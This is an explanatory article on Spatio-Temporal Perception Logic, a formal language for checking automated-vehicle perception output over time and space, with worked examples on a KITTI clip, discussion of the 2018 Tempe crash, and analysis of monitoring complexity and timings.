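# Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic: Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues on formal requirements for automated-vehicle perception

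## Why the authors want written requirements for learned perception

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) is a formal language for stating requirements on the output of a vehicle's perception system over time and across space. An engineer writes a requirement as a formula, and a program checks recorded driving data against it. Hekmatnejad and Hoxha introduced the language with Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, Yezhou Yang and Georgios Fainekos in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). The International Journal of Robotics Research published the paper in January 2024.

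A perception system consists of sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) and software that uses their signals to determine which objects surround a vehicle and where they are. Much of that software is machine-learned. A neural network learns to recognize cyclists from labeled examples, and nobody has written down what makes a patch of an image a cyclist in terms of pixels. Testers therefore lack the usual specification to test against. The authors put requirements on the network's output rather than on its internal workings.

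The output passes through three stages. A detector finds the objects in an image and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. A classifier gives each object a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Some networks, such as the SqueezeDet network the authors use, do both jobs. A tracker then gives each object an identifier that should stay the same in later frames. In *PerceMon*, for instance, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) paired the detector YOLO with the tracker SORT, which predicts an object's next position from its motion and matches new detections to old ones.

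Together these stages produce a data stream: a sequence of time-stamped frames, each holding a list of objects. Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, give a small example, here without the box coordinates:

| Frame | Object identifier | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Car | 0.90 |
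| 1 | 1 | Car | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | Car | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | Pedestrian | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3 | Car | 0.95 |

Every row is plausible by itself. Across rows, object 2 turns from a car into a pedestrian, and with more confidence than before.

Accuracy scores that treat each frame separately miss this kind of fault. Suppose a camera films one cyclist for 100 frames at ten frames a second. System A mislabels the cyclist in the first ten frames only. System B mislabels the cyclist in one frame out of every ten, evenly spaced. Both are 90% accurate. But A changes its label once and then keeps the correct one for nine seconds, while B changes its label 20 times and never labels the cyclist correctly for a full second. Software that uses the label to forecast where the cyclist will go can work with A but may be unable to work with B.

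Hekmatnejad and colleagues give a real example from KITTI, a dataset of traffic recorded in Karlsruhe. In a clip of six frames spanning 0.2 seconds, SqueezeDet labels an object a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. They require that a newly detected object receives a class within one second, after which the class stays the same until the object disappears. They count the clip as a violation. But the same sentence could also mean that the class may change during the first second, in which case a 0.2-second clip cannot violate it. Writing the requirement as a formula forces a choice between the two readings. For systems that cannot meet this requirement, they also offer a looser one, which requires the right class in at least four frames out of five.

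### What a written requirement is for

Deshmukh came to this problem from the car industry. He was a Principal Research Engineer at Toyota R&D before becoming an associate professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), according to UC Riverside's seminar announcement, *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (2025). He, Fainekos and Yang were principal investigators on the project behind the logic. The US National Science Foundation funded the project from 2021 through 2024, according to its public abstract, CPS-VO's *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*.

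Deshmukh explained the idea to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, in 2019, after he and others had tested SqueezeDet and YOLO with an earlier logic. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, reported that work. Deshmukh said that people who watch a video rely on "certain assumptions about persistence", so they expect a car in one frame to be somewhere nearby in the next. He called this one of several "sanity conditions" that a perception algorithm should satisfy before anyone deploys it. Checking such a condition doesn't require ground truth, the correct answer for each frame, which people usually have to supply by hand. For example, if an algorithm changes an object's class twice in three frames, at least one of its labels is wrong, whatever the object is.

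The STPL paper makes four arguments for writing such conditions down formally, the most basic of which concerns measurement. Metrics for image classifiers ignore relations between frames, and the authors argue that a tracker can detect a misclassification but cannot assess how frequent or severe such errors are. A formula can specify the frequency that matters, as the four-out-of-five version does.

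They also want requirements that a machine can use. Search-based testing, in which a program generates scenarios to find one where the vehicle fails, needs a precise definition of failure. It also needs assumptions about perception, because a crash in simulation is weak evidence about the controller if perception had already violated every assumption the controller relies on. Monitoring needs the same precision, since a program can only detect violations of a precisely stated rule.

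The commercial argument is that carmakers and the suppliers of their perception components need to agree on what those components must do. For example, they need to settle whether a classifier must get every object within lidar range right, or every object above a certain size in pixels. Without an agreed answer, Hekmatnejad and colleagues write, any behavior is acceptable and nobody can test the component. In a project poster, *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) also ask for how many frames an object may be misclassified and how long the system should keep tracking an object hidden behind another. They say that carmakers and suppliers have no formal way to exchange such requirements. The investigators offer no survey of the industry to support this description, though Hoxha and Fainekos both work in it, at Toyota's North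 American research institute.

Finally, engineers can use a formula to search thousands of hours of recordings for stretches that violate a requirement, then rebuild those stretches in simulation. They can also use it to compare a system's performance on real and simulated data. Not needing ground truth matters most here, because labeling a large archive by hand is slow and expensive.

### The Tempe crash

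Hekmatnejad and colleagues open their paper with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. A year later, Deshmukh said in a USC Viterbi article that the crash had suggested "some issue with the way this perception algorithm has been trained". The article repeated an early account that the software had treated the woman as a "false positive". The US National Transportation Safety Board later reported different findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

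Uber's software forecast an object's path from two things. One was a goal typical of its class: a vehicle in a lane would keep driving along that lane. The other was its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

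| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
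| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the perception system never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing.

A steadier label would not have been enough, though. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some tracking history, but it still predicted movement along the left lane because vehicles and bicycles usually travel that way. The software also did not assign a goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a person's path from her observed speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

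Other decisions had little to do with perception. When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second without alerting the operator when the delay began. Uber had designed this delay because it feared false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if the maximum braking it was permitted could still prevent the collision, not if it could only soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars shared frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact, and her phone was streaming a video.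 The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

This recording should fail a check of the class-stability requirement. Even on the lenient reading, the one-second allowance ran out 4.6 seconds before impact, and the class kept changing after that. The check would have been useful only if it had failed on an earlier drive. That is conceivable, because Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block.

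The requirement, however, applies to a single object that changes class, so it depends on that object keeping the same identifier. According to the NTSB, the software handled the pedestrian as a new object at each reclassification. If it also issued a new identifier each time, which the investigators do not settle, then it recorded several short-lived objects that never changed class, and each satisfied the requirement. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker assigns identifiers correctly, and the requirement can catch the reclassifications only if that assumption holds. A system that classified the pedestrian as a vehicle throughout would also have passed.

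A failed check doesn't brake a car, either. It would have pointed engineers to the flicker, and they would have decided what to do next. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, added a goal for jaywalkers and stopped suppressing emergency braking. Uber then replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included all of these changes and others, so the replay doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

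### From signals to objects

Engineers already had a formal language for requirements over time. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) describes how numerical signals, such as speed or distance, may develop. With $d$ for the distance to the car ahead in meters and $v$ for speed in meters per second, an engineer could write

$$\Box\,(d < 10 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\; v < 5)$$

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the gap falls below 10 meters, speed must drop below 5 meters per second within two seconds. Earlier researchers had used STL this way to test whole vehicles that included learned perception.

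It works because $d$ and $v$ exist at every moment and the engineer can name them in advance. A perception system's output is a list whose length changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that STL can represent such a list by reserving slots, but only for a fixed number of objects. Twenty slots, each holding a class, a confidence and four box coordinates, require 120 signals. A rule about every object needs 20 copies, a rule about every pair needs 190, and a twenty-first object has no slot. STL also cannot compare an object in this frame with an object in an earlier one.

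Researchers are still working on this mismatch. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about monitors that rely on a few state variables, but take the opposite approach. Their logic works directly on embeddings, the numerical vectors in which a network encodes sensor data, instead of on quantities that another learned module must first extract.

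Deshmukh and Fainekos, with Adel Dokhanchi and Heni Ben Amor, kept the list of objects and changed the logic. Their Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) appeared in 2018. It has object quantifiers ("for every object in this frame", "for some object in this frame"), a freeze operator that stores the current frame for later comparison, and functions that look up an object's attributes. The example in the patent application by the same four, Fainekos and colleagues, concerns a car that follows a cyclist. If an object is a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, then over the next five frames it must remain a cyclist with confidence above 0.6:

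$$\Box\big(x.\,\forall id_1@x,\ (C(x,id_1)=\text{Cyclist} \wedge P(x,id_1)>0.7) \rightarrow \Box\,(y.\,((x\le y \wedge y\le x+5) \rightarrow (C(y,id_1)=\text{Cyclist} \wedge P(y,id_1)>0.6)))\big)$$

The outer box makes the rule apply at every frame. The freeze operator "$x.$" stores the current frame as $x$, and $\forall id_1@x$ covers every object in that frame. $C$ gives an object's class and $P$ gives the confidence. The inner part looks up the same identifier in later frames $y$, up to five frames after $x$. The second threshold is lower so that the confidence can vary slightly.

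The "quality" in the name refers to the result, which is a number rather than just true or false. A positive number means that the data satisfy the formula. Comparing a confidence with a threshold gives the margin between them, and comparing classes gives plus or minus infinity. "And" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. Suppose the confidence for a cyclist starts at 0.8 and falls no lower than 0.64. The formula's value for that starting frame is 0.04, a narrow pass. If the class changes to pedestrian in one of the five frames, the value is −0.1, because the initial confidence was 0.1 above 0.7, the threshold for the rule to apply.

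A missing object also scores minus infinity, so the formula treats a cyclist who rides out of the picture like one the detector lost. Balakrishnan and colleagues later dealt with this in a similar rule by exempting objects near the edge of the image. In one KITTI recording, SqueezeDet reported a pedestrian in place of the cyclist for two frames. Fainekos and colleagues wrote a relaxed version of the cyclist rule for this case, which accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist had been. They would use this version if the motion-prediction software can tolerate the switch. Uber's software could not in March 2018 but could after the changes, so whether the same flicker is a fault depends on the software that uses the output.

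The 40-pixel rule is close to the limit of what TQTL can express about space. It compares one number, the distance between the centers of two boxes. TQTL has no expression for a region, such as the overlap of two boxes, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues argue that it cannot express requirements about overlap or about one object hiding another. They also include the rule that objects must not "teleport" between frames, although a limit on center distance already covers part of that rule. TQTL permits custom functions, so an engineer could write one that returns the overlap of two boxes, but the spatial reasoning would then be in program code, outside the requirement that carmaker and supplier are supposed to share. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also want to express 3D requirements, such as that every bounding box contain at least one lidar point, because a box with none marks an object that the laser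 never hit. STPL keeps TQTL's quantifiers and freeze operator and adds regions that formulas can refer to.

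## Writing a requirement in the logic

A monitoring program evaluates an STPL formula at the first frame of a data stream and returns true or false. The formula can still cover the whole stream because its operators move the evaluation from frame to frame. Unlike TQTL, STPL does not measure by how much the data pass or fail; Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave that to future work.

Most of the examples below use the six-frame KITTI clip in which SqueezeDet wavers between "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The authors list every box in it, in pixels from the top left corner of the image. Three of the objects have these classes and horizontal extents:

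| Frame | Car 1 | Object 2 | Pedestrian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58–220 | Cyclist, 479–690 | 522–632 |
| 1 | 61–217 | Cyclist, 493–699 | 877–972 |
| 2 | 58–220 | Pedestrian, 511–724 | 911–1001 |
| 3 | 56–216 | Cyclist, 493–705 | 541–649 |
| 4 | 53–217 | Pedestrian, 551–658 | Absent |
| 5 | 52–216 | Cyclist, 506–695 | 552–669 |

The authors assigned the identifiers by hand, and they note that some of them do not follow the same object throughout.

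### Time, objects and stored frames

The basic temporal operators are "next" ($\bigcirc$) and "until", with "previous" ($\odot$) and "since" as their counterparts for the past. "Always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) can be defined from "until". Object quantifiers range over the objects in whichever frame the evaluation has reached:

$$\Diamond\,\exists id_1.\,\exists id_2.\,(id_1\neq id_2 \wedge C(id_1)=C(id_2))$$

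The formula means that in at least one frame, two different objects have the same class. The clip satisfies it, for instance in frame 2, where objects 2 and 3 are both pedestrians.

Comparing an object with its own past or future takes the freeze operator. STPL attaches it to the quantifier, as in this rule that every object must reappear in the next frame with the same class:

$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\,\big(\bigcirc\top \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\exists id_2.\,(id_1=id_2 \wedge C(id_1)=C(id_2))\big)$$

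The "$@x$" ties $id_1$ to the stored frame $x$. When $\bigcirc$ moves the evaluation one frame ahead, $C(id_1)$ is still the class in frame $x$, while $C(id_2)$ is the class in the new frame. Without the "$@x$", both would come from the new frame and the comparison would always succeed. The condition $\bigcirc\top$ means "there is a next frame", so the rule does not apply to the last frame.

The stored frame also works as a stopwatch. The expression $\tau-x$ gives the seconds since frame $x$, and $\mathcal F-x$ gives the number of frames. The following formula requires that some car in the current frame reach a confidence above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds:

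$$\exists id_1@x.\,\big(C(id_1)=\text{Car} \wedge \Diamond(\tau-x\le 1.5 \wedge \exists id_2.\,(id_1=id_2 \wedge P(id_2)>0.9))\big)$$

A formula can limit both the number of frames and the time. One of the authors' requirements is that a new object stay present for the next two frames, as long as they arrive within one second. At 25 frames a second, two frames take 0.08 seconds, so the time limit normally makes no difference. But if the camera stalls and the next frame arrives 1.2 seconds later, the requirement doesn't apply to that frame.

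Besides class and confidence, the built-in functions give the area of a box, the position of its edges and center, and the distance between two such points. These are all measured in the image, not on the road. One example searches for an object moving to the right and finds a pedestrian who was walking left, but more slowly than the camera was moving left.

These comparisons can also be too exact. The authors write a rule that no car's box may ever grow, meant to describe traffic that moves at least as fast as the test vehicle. The clip violates it because the box of car 1 grows by 1.5% between frames 1 and 2, from 20,436 to 20,736 square pixels, which could easily be jitter in the detector. The grammar allows a factor in such comparisons, so an engineer could tolerate growth of up to, say, 10%, but has to write that factor into the rule.

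### Regions

Everything so far compares numbers or labels, as TQTL does. For regions, STPL borrows from $\mathcal{S}4_u$, a logic of topological spaces in which an expression stands for a set of points. These expressions are called spatial terms. The simplest is $\sigma(id)$, the region an object occupies, usually its bounding box. An engineer can take the intersection ($\sqcap$) or union ($\sqcup$) of spatial terms, or the complement of one, which is everything outside its region. Another operator gives the interior, the region without its boundary. It can distinguish boxes that overlap from boxes that only touch, because two boxes with a common edge share points but their interiors don't.

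A region is neither true nor false, so a formula needs a way to get from one to the other. The operator $\boxed{\exists}$ is true if a region contains at least one point. Two boxes are therefore disjoint if

$$\neg\,\boxed{\exists}\,(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2))$$

The authors use this in a rule for pedestrians detected with a confidence above 0.8. For the next second, the confidence must stay above 0.7 and the pedestrian's box must not overlap any other. The clip satisfies the rule, but only because the highest confidence for a pedestrian is exactly 0.80, so the rule never applies.

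The logic can also combine regions across time. "Spatial always", written $\Box^s$, intersects an object's regions over all frames from the current one on. "Spatial eventually", written $\Diamond^s$, takes their union. For car 1, spatial always gives the pixels inside its box in all six frames. They form a rectangle 155 pixels wide and 112 pixels high, from 61 to 216 horizontally and from 152 to 264 vertically. Spatial eventually gives every pixel the box covered at least once, and these pixels do not form a rectangle. Both operators accept time limits.

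The order of the operators matters. Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate this with a region that drifts across four frames, at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 seconds. The first three positions share some points, but no point is in all four, so $\boxed{\exists}\,\Box^s p$ is false. $\Box\,\boxed{\exists}\,p$ is true because the region contains some point in every frame.

Together the two operators can make a formula much shorter. To require that every object keep its position and size in the image, an engineer can store each box and compare it with the box in every later frame. Or the engineer can write

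$$\Box\,\forall id_1.\,\big(\Box^s\sigma(id_1)=\Diamond^s\sigma(id_1)\big)$$

The intersection of a series of boxes equals their union only if all the boxes are identical. The authors find this version more readable, which is true for readers who already know what the small $s$ does.

A requirement about occlusion combines most of these pieces. Suppose that an object with high confidence, well inside the image, is missing from the next frame. Then something should have hidden it. With $id_1$ for the vanished object and $id_2$ for some other object, the core of the formula is

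$$\boxed{\exists}\,\big((\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2))\sqcup(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\bigcirc^s\sigma(id_2))\big)$$

The vanished object's last box must overlap the other object's box in the same frame or the next one ($\bigcirc^s$ takes the region from the next frame). Deshmukh and colleagues also give a version without spatial terms, which requires the centers of the two boxes to be close together. They call it less realistic, since it infers overlap from the distance between the centers. A threshold that suits two distant pedestrians will be far too small for a truck that fills a third of the image.

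The logic's existing vocabulary covers less of what three-dimensional requirements need. One such requirement is that a detected car to the left of the test vehicle must have lidar points in its box unless another car hides it. To write it, the authors add functions for whether a box is empty, whether two objects are both visible from a given point, and which direction an object is traveling. The visibility function computes most of the geometry in program code outside the formula. Custom functions in TQTL have the same weakness. The authors plan to let users define their own functions.

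### A cyclist who becomes a pedestrian

The formula for the class-stability requirement settles which of its two readings applies by treating "not yet classified" as class 0. An object of class 0 has one second to get a class. For all other objects, the rule is

$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\,\big(C(id_1)>0 \rightarrow \Box\,\forall id_2.\,((\mathcal F-x\ge 1 \wedge id_2=id_1)\rightarrow C(id_2)=C(id_1))\big)$$

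Under the strict reading of the requirement, the one-second grace period applies only to objects without a class, and the first class an object receives is final.

The clip fails the requirement. With frame 0 stored as $x$, object 2 is a cyclist. The classes match in frame 1, but in frame 2 the object is a pedestrian, so the last equation is false. A single false case makes "for every object" false, which makes the outer "always" false too.

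The boxes suggest that the two pedestrian labels have different causes, which the formula cannot distinguish. In frame 2, the box is 213 pixels wide, about as wide as the cyclist's box in the frames before and after, so SqueezeDet seems to have given the same detection a new label. In frame 4, the box is only 107 pixels wide and lies almost exactly where pedestrian 3 was a frame earlier, so the identifier has probably passed from the detection of the rider and bicycle together to a separate detection of the rider alone.

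The clip also fails the looser four-out-of-five version, because object 2 is labeled a cyclist in only three of any five consecutive frames. The grammar has no operator for counting, so a formula for this version has to describe the permitted patterns, for example by requiring that if one of the five labels is wrong, the other four are right.

The formula also differs from the English sentence, which requires an object to keep its class only until it disappears. Object 4 is a pedestrian in frame 0, is missing from the next two frames and returns in frame 3 as a car. This satisfies the sentence but violates the formula. The 2022 version of the part for unclassified objects has a related problem. It requires an object, once classified, to be present in every remaining frame, so an object that later leaves the picture violates it. This problem could not have shown up in the clip, because every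 object there has a class from the start.

### Two formulas that miss their meaning

Another of the authors' requirements concerns the camera's frame rate. It should be high enough that the box of every detected car overlaps the car's earlier box by at least 10% over three frames. They formalize it like this:

$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\,\Big(\odot_w\forall id_3.\,(id_1\neq id_3) \rightarrow \Box\,\big(1\le\mathcal F-x\le 3 \rightarrow \forall id_2.\,(id_1=id_2 \rightarrow \tfrac{\text{Area}(\sigma(id_1)\,\sqcap\,\sigma(id_2))}{\text{Area}(\sigma(id_2))}\ge 0.1)\big)\Big)$$

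The opening condition selects new objects, which are those whose identifiers did not appear in the previous frame. The $w$ marks a weak operator, which is true when there is no previous frame, so all objects in frame 0 count as new. The rest compares each new object's first box with its box in each of the next three frames.

Car 1 passes easily. Its box in frame 1 lies entirely inside its box in frame 0, which gives a ratio of 1.0. The ratios for frames 2 and 3 are 0.94 and 0.89.

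But the formula contains no test for "car", so it applies to every object. Pedestrian 3's box at first spans pixels 522 to 632, and one frame later it spans pixels 877 to 972. The two boxes do not overlap, so the ratio is 0 and the clip violates the formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, however, report that the clip satisfies it.

This verdict depends on reading the opening operator as "previous", which is how the authors explain the same condition in another requirement. If it meant "next", the condition would pick out objects that are about to disappear. The clip would then pass, but the formula would never test car 1. With the operator read as "previous", adding $C(id_1)=\text{Car}$ to the opening condition gives both the intended meaning and the reported result. The authors may have run a version that included it.

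Even the repaired formula is weaker than the English requirement. A new car, object 4, appears in frame 3 and is gone in frame 4. It satisfies the formula because there is no later box to compare, even though its box never overlapped an earlier one. If "at least three frames" is meant to require that the car stay in view that long, the formula must require that too.

The other slip is in *PerceMon*, where Balakrishnan and colleagues used a closely related logic to monitor a simulated car. One of their rules is that each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. In STPL's notation, they print

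$$\forall id_1@x.\,\odot\,\exists id_2.\,(id_1=id_2 \rightarrow \text{overlap}(id_1,id_2)\ge 0.3)$$

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so this formula is satisfied if the previous frame contains any object with a different identifier. In frame 1, pedestrian 3's box has jumped more than 300 pixels, but frame 0 also contains car 1. With car 1 as $id_2$, "$id_1=id_2$" is false, so the implication is true and the jump passes. The formula can detect an object's jump only if that object was alone in the previous frame.

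There are two ways to repair the rule. One is to replace "there exists" with "for every", so that any object in the previous frame with the same identifier must overlap. New objects then pass, because they have no earlier box to compare. The other is to keep "there exists" and replace the implication with "and", which requires an earlier box to exist, so every new object fails. *PerceMon* uses that combination correctly in the neighboring rule, that a confidently detected object must already have been there one frame earlier. For smooth movement, the authors probably wanted "for every", since a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van hasn't moved abruptly. The paper reports only computing times for this rule, so the mistake does not undermine any finding about a detector.

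### Help with writing formulas

These mistakes are easy to make, and people who design temporal logics have made them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call STPL formulas "rather complex even for experts". To address this complexity, Jacob Anderson, Hekmatnejad and Fainekos presented PyFoReL, a small language that resembles Python, in 2022. An engineer builds a requirement from separate modules, and PyFoReL ensures that the result is a valid STPL formula.

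Notation is a further obstacle, even for simple requirements. Anderson's master's thesis, *Formal Requirements Toolkit for Testing and Monitoring Temporal Logic-based Specifications* (2023), gives the example of a server that must grant every request within ten time units. An engineer writes this rule as `always (req implies eventually[0:10] gnt)` for the monitoring tool RTAMT and as `[](req -> <>_[0,10] gnt)` for DP-TaLiRo. A third tool, TLTk, does not accept temporal-logic text without extra work. Anderson built a toolkit that reads six temporal logics, including TQTL and STPL, into a common form that programs can translate, and connected PyFoReL to it.

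Neither tool would have caught the slips above, because both formulas are valid but mean something other than what was intended. Modules may help a little, since an engineer with a ready-made piece for "every new car" is less likely to forget the word "car".

As a next step, Deshmukh and colleagues would connect PyFoReL, or STPL directly, to a large language model, so that an engineer could start from an English sentence. They point to translators for simpler temporal logics that already worked well enough to be useful. But they warn that such models cannot be relied on to translate correctly every time, so STPL will need tools for verifying and debugging formulas. The warning dates from 2023, and language models have since become far more capable, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would get a formula wrong.

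A better translator would still encounter English sentences with two readings. It could list both, but someone who knows what the requirement is for has to choose between them. That person may not be able to read the formula, but can check it against small invented data streams. For the rule about smooth movement, a stream needs only two frames and two objects, one that stays still and one that jumps across the image. This stream should clearly fail, but it satisfies the formula printed in *PerceMon*.

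## Checking a data stream against a requirement

The program that evaluates STPL formulas works offline, which means it needs the whole recording before it starts. Hekmatnejad and colleagues released it as open-source software. Its running time depends heavily on how an engineer writes the formula. On the same 200 frames, the running times of two formulas for the same requirement differ by a factor of about 360.

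### Backwards through the frames

The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves small parts of the problem first and stores the answers for reuse. It splits the formula into subformulas and starts with the innermost. In the class-stability rule, the innermost part checks whether an object has the same class as in the stored frame. An "always" around it extends the check to all later frames, and a second "always" around that repeats the process with each frame as the stored one.

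For each stored frame, the algorithm starts at the end of the recording and moves backwards. A condition holds from frame 3 onwards if it holds in frame 3 and also from frame 4 onwards, and by the time the algorithm reaches frame 3 it already has the answer for frame 4. It therefore needs to keep results for only two frames at a time. With frame 0 of the KITTI clip stored, the results for object 2 are:

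| Frame | Class | Same as in frame 0 | Same from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cyclist | True | True |
| 4 | Pedestrian | False | False |
| 3 | Cyclist | True | False |
| 2 | Pedestrian | False | False |
| 1 | Cyclist | True | False |

The rule does not compare frame 0 with itself, so frame 0 takes the value "false" from frame 1. The algorithm then repeats the pass with each later frame stored in turn. The result is false for stored frames 0 to 4 and true for frame 5, which has no later frame that could conflict with it. The algorithm evaluates the outer "always" backwards over these six results and gets false, which is the result for the whole clip. A six-frame clip has 21 pairs of a stored and a current frame, and a 200-frame clip has 20,100.

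For each pair, the algorithm also tries every assignment of objects to the formula's variables. With three variables, 5 objects give 5³ = 125 assignments and 40 objects give 64,000. If the formula contains spatial terms, the algorithm computes regions in the same backward order, using intersection for "and" and union for "or".

Deshmukh and colleagues say their implementation focuses on future operators and excludes past ones. That would leave out "previous", so they may have run the frame-rate requirement with "next" instead, which would explain the verdict they report for it.

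### Why the full logic is hard to monitor

Monitoring the full logic is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input, with no limit on time. No known algorithm solves a PSPACE-hard problem in polynomial time.

STPL takes its freeze operator from Timed Propositional Temporal Logic, and with it the difficulty of checking formulas with nested stored frames. A formula can store one frame, then another, and compare both with a third. The result for the inner stored frame then depends on the outer one, so the algorithm cannot compute it once and reuse it. Five nested stored frames in a 200-frame recording allow about 2.8 billion combinations.

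Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore define a fragment of "almost arbitrarily nested" formulas. In these, no time or object variable may appear inside the scope of another freeze operator. This formula belongs to the fragment:

$$x_1.\,\Box\,\big(\mathcal F-x_1>2 \,\wedge\, x_2.\,\Diamond(\tau-x_2<0.01)\big)$$

This one does not:

$$x_1.\,\Box\, x_2.\,\Diamond\,\big(\mathcal F-x_1>2 \,\wedge\, \tau-x_2<0.01\big)$$

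Both formulas contain the same two comparisons. In the upper formula, the part that begins with $x_2$ contains no other variable, so the algorithm can evaluate it once per frame and look up the result later. In the lower formula, $x_1$ appears inside that part, so the value of that part depends on $x_1$.

Most of the paper's requirements fit into the fragment. One exception is the requirement that if an object leaves the image on the right and reappears within the next second, it must reappear from the right. This requirement compares the object's position in two stored frames.

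For formulas in the fragment, the running time is at most proportional to

$$n^{k}\cdot v\cdot|\varphi|\cdot N^2\cdot K\cdot c$$

| Factor | Meaning | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $n^k$ | Most objects in any frame, to the power of the number of object variables in use together | The algorithm tries every assignment |
| $v$ | Number of freeze variables | Each needs its own set of passes |
| $\lvert\varphi\rvert$ | Number of subformulas | Each needs a value at every step |
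| $N^2$ | Number of frames, squared | Every frame takes a turn as the stored one |
| $K$ | Cost of one region operation | It depends on the image resolution |
| $c$ | Most frames within one of the formula's time limits | A region operator with a time limit goes through all of them |

The bound is polynomial only while $k$ is fixed, and the fragment does not fix $k$. It restricts freeze operators, but an engineer can still nest object quantifiers without them to any depth. This alone makes monitoring PSPACE-hard, even for a single frame that contains one car and one pedestrian. If "is a car" stands for "true", a chain of "for every object" and "for some object" can express any Boolean statement of the form "for every value of $a$ there is a value of $b$ such that for every value of $c$...". Deciding whether such statements are true is the textbook PSPACE-complete problem. However, the paper's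 examples need at most four or five object variables.

### Lists of rectangles

The number of rectangles needed to represent a region can also grow rapidly. If the program stores each region as a list of rectangles, the union of a region with $a$ rectangles and one with $b$ has up to $a+b$ rectangles. Their intersection has up to $a\times b$, since every rectangle in one list may overlap every rectangle in the other. The spatial version of "until" applies both operations at every frame.

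Hekmatnejad and colleagues calculate how many rectangles this can produce over five frames. A single spatial "until" yields at most 5. If both of its sides are also "until" terms, the maximum is 325, and another level of nesting raises it to 2,829,125. A KITTI image has fewer than half a million pixels, so most of these rectangles would cover pixels that others already cover.

A quadtree avoids this repetition. It divides the image into quarters, then keeps dividing any quarter that the region only partly covers, down to a fixed resolution. However many rectangles went into a region, the tree never has more cells than the image has at that resolution. A union or intersection then visits each node at most once, which gives the large but constant factor $K$. The paper's own tool merges the fragments after each region operation.

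This problem does not arise for many formulas. "Spatial always", for example, only intersects boxes, and the intersection of any number of boxes is a single box, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the recording.

### Timings, and how to choose a formula

The authors timed six formulas on driving videos from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, with at most 20 to 24 objects in a frame. They used a Windows 10 machine with a 1.8 GHz Intel Core i7-8550U processor and 16 GB of memory, and called the monitor, which they wrote in C, from Matlab. The times are in seconds, and the numbers in brackets are the authors' own for their formulas:

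| Requirement | Object variables | Stores a frame | 25 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects stay inside a given rectangle (9) | 1 | No | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Some object moves to the right (10) | 2 | Yes | 0.132 | 2.76 | 11.31 |
| Boxes never change, comparing stored boxes (14) | 2 | Yes | 1.25 | 16.32 | 63.52 |
| Boxes never change, comparing intersection and union (15) | 1 | No | 0.006 | 0.119 | 0.176 |
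| Vanished objects were hidden, judged by overlap (16) | 3 | Yes | 2.23 | 16.07 | 46.88 |
| Vanished objects were hidden, judged by distance (17) | 3 | Yes | 1.16 | 10.41 | 33.69 |

Formula 15 is a shorter way of writing formula 14, with one object variable instead of two and no stored frame. The scene has 200 frames and lasts eight seconds at 25 frames a second. Checking formula 14 takes about eight times that long, while checking formula 15 takes a fraction of a second.

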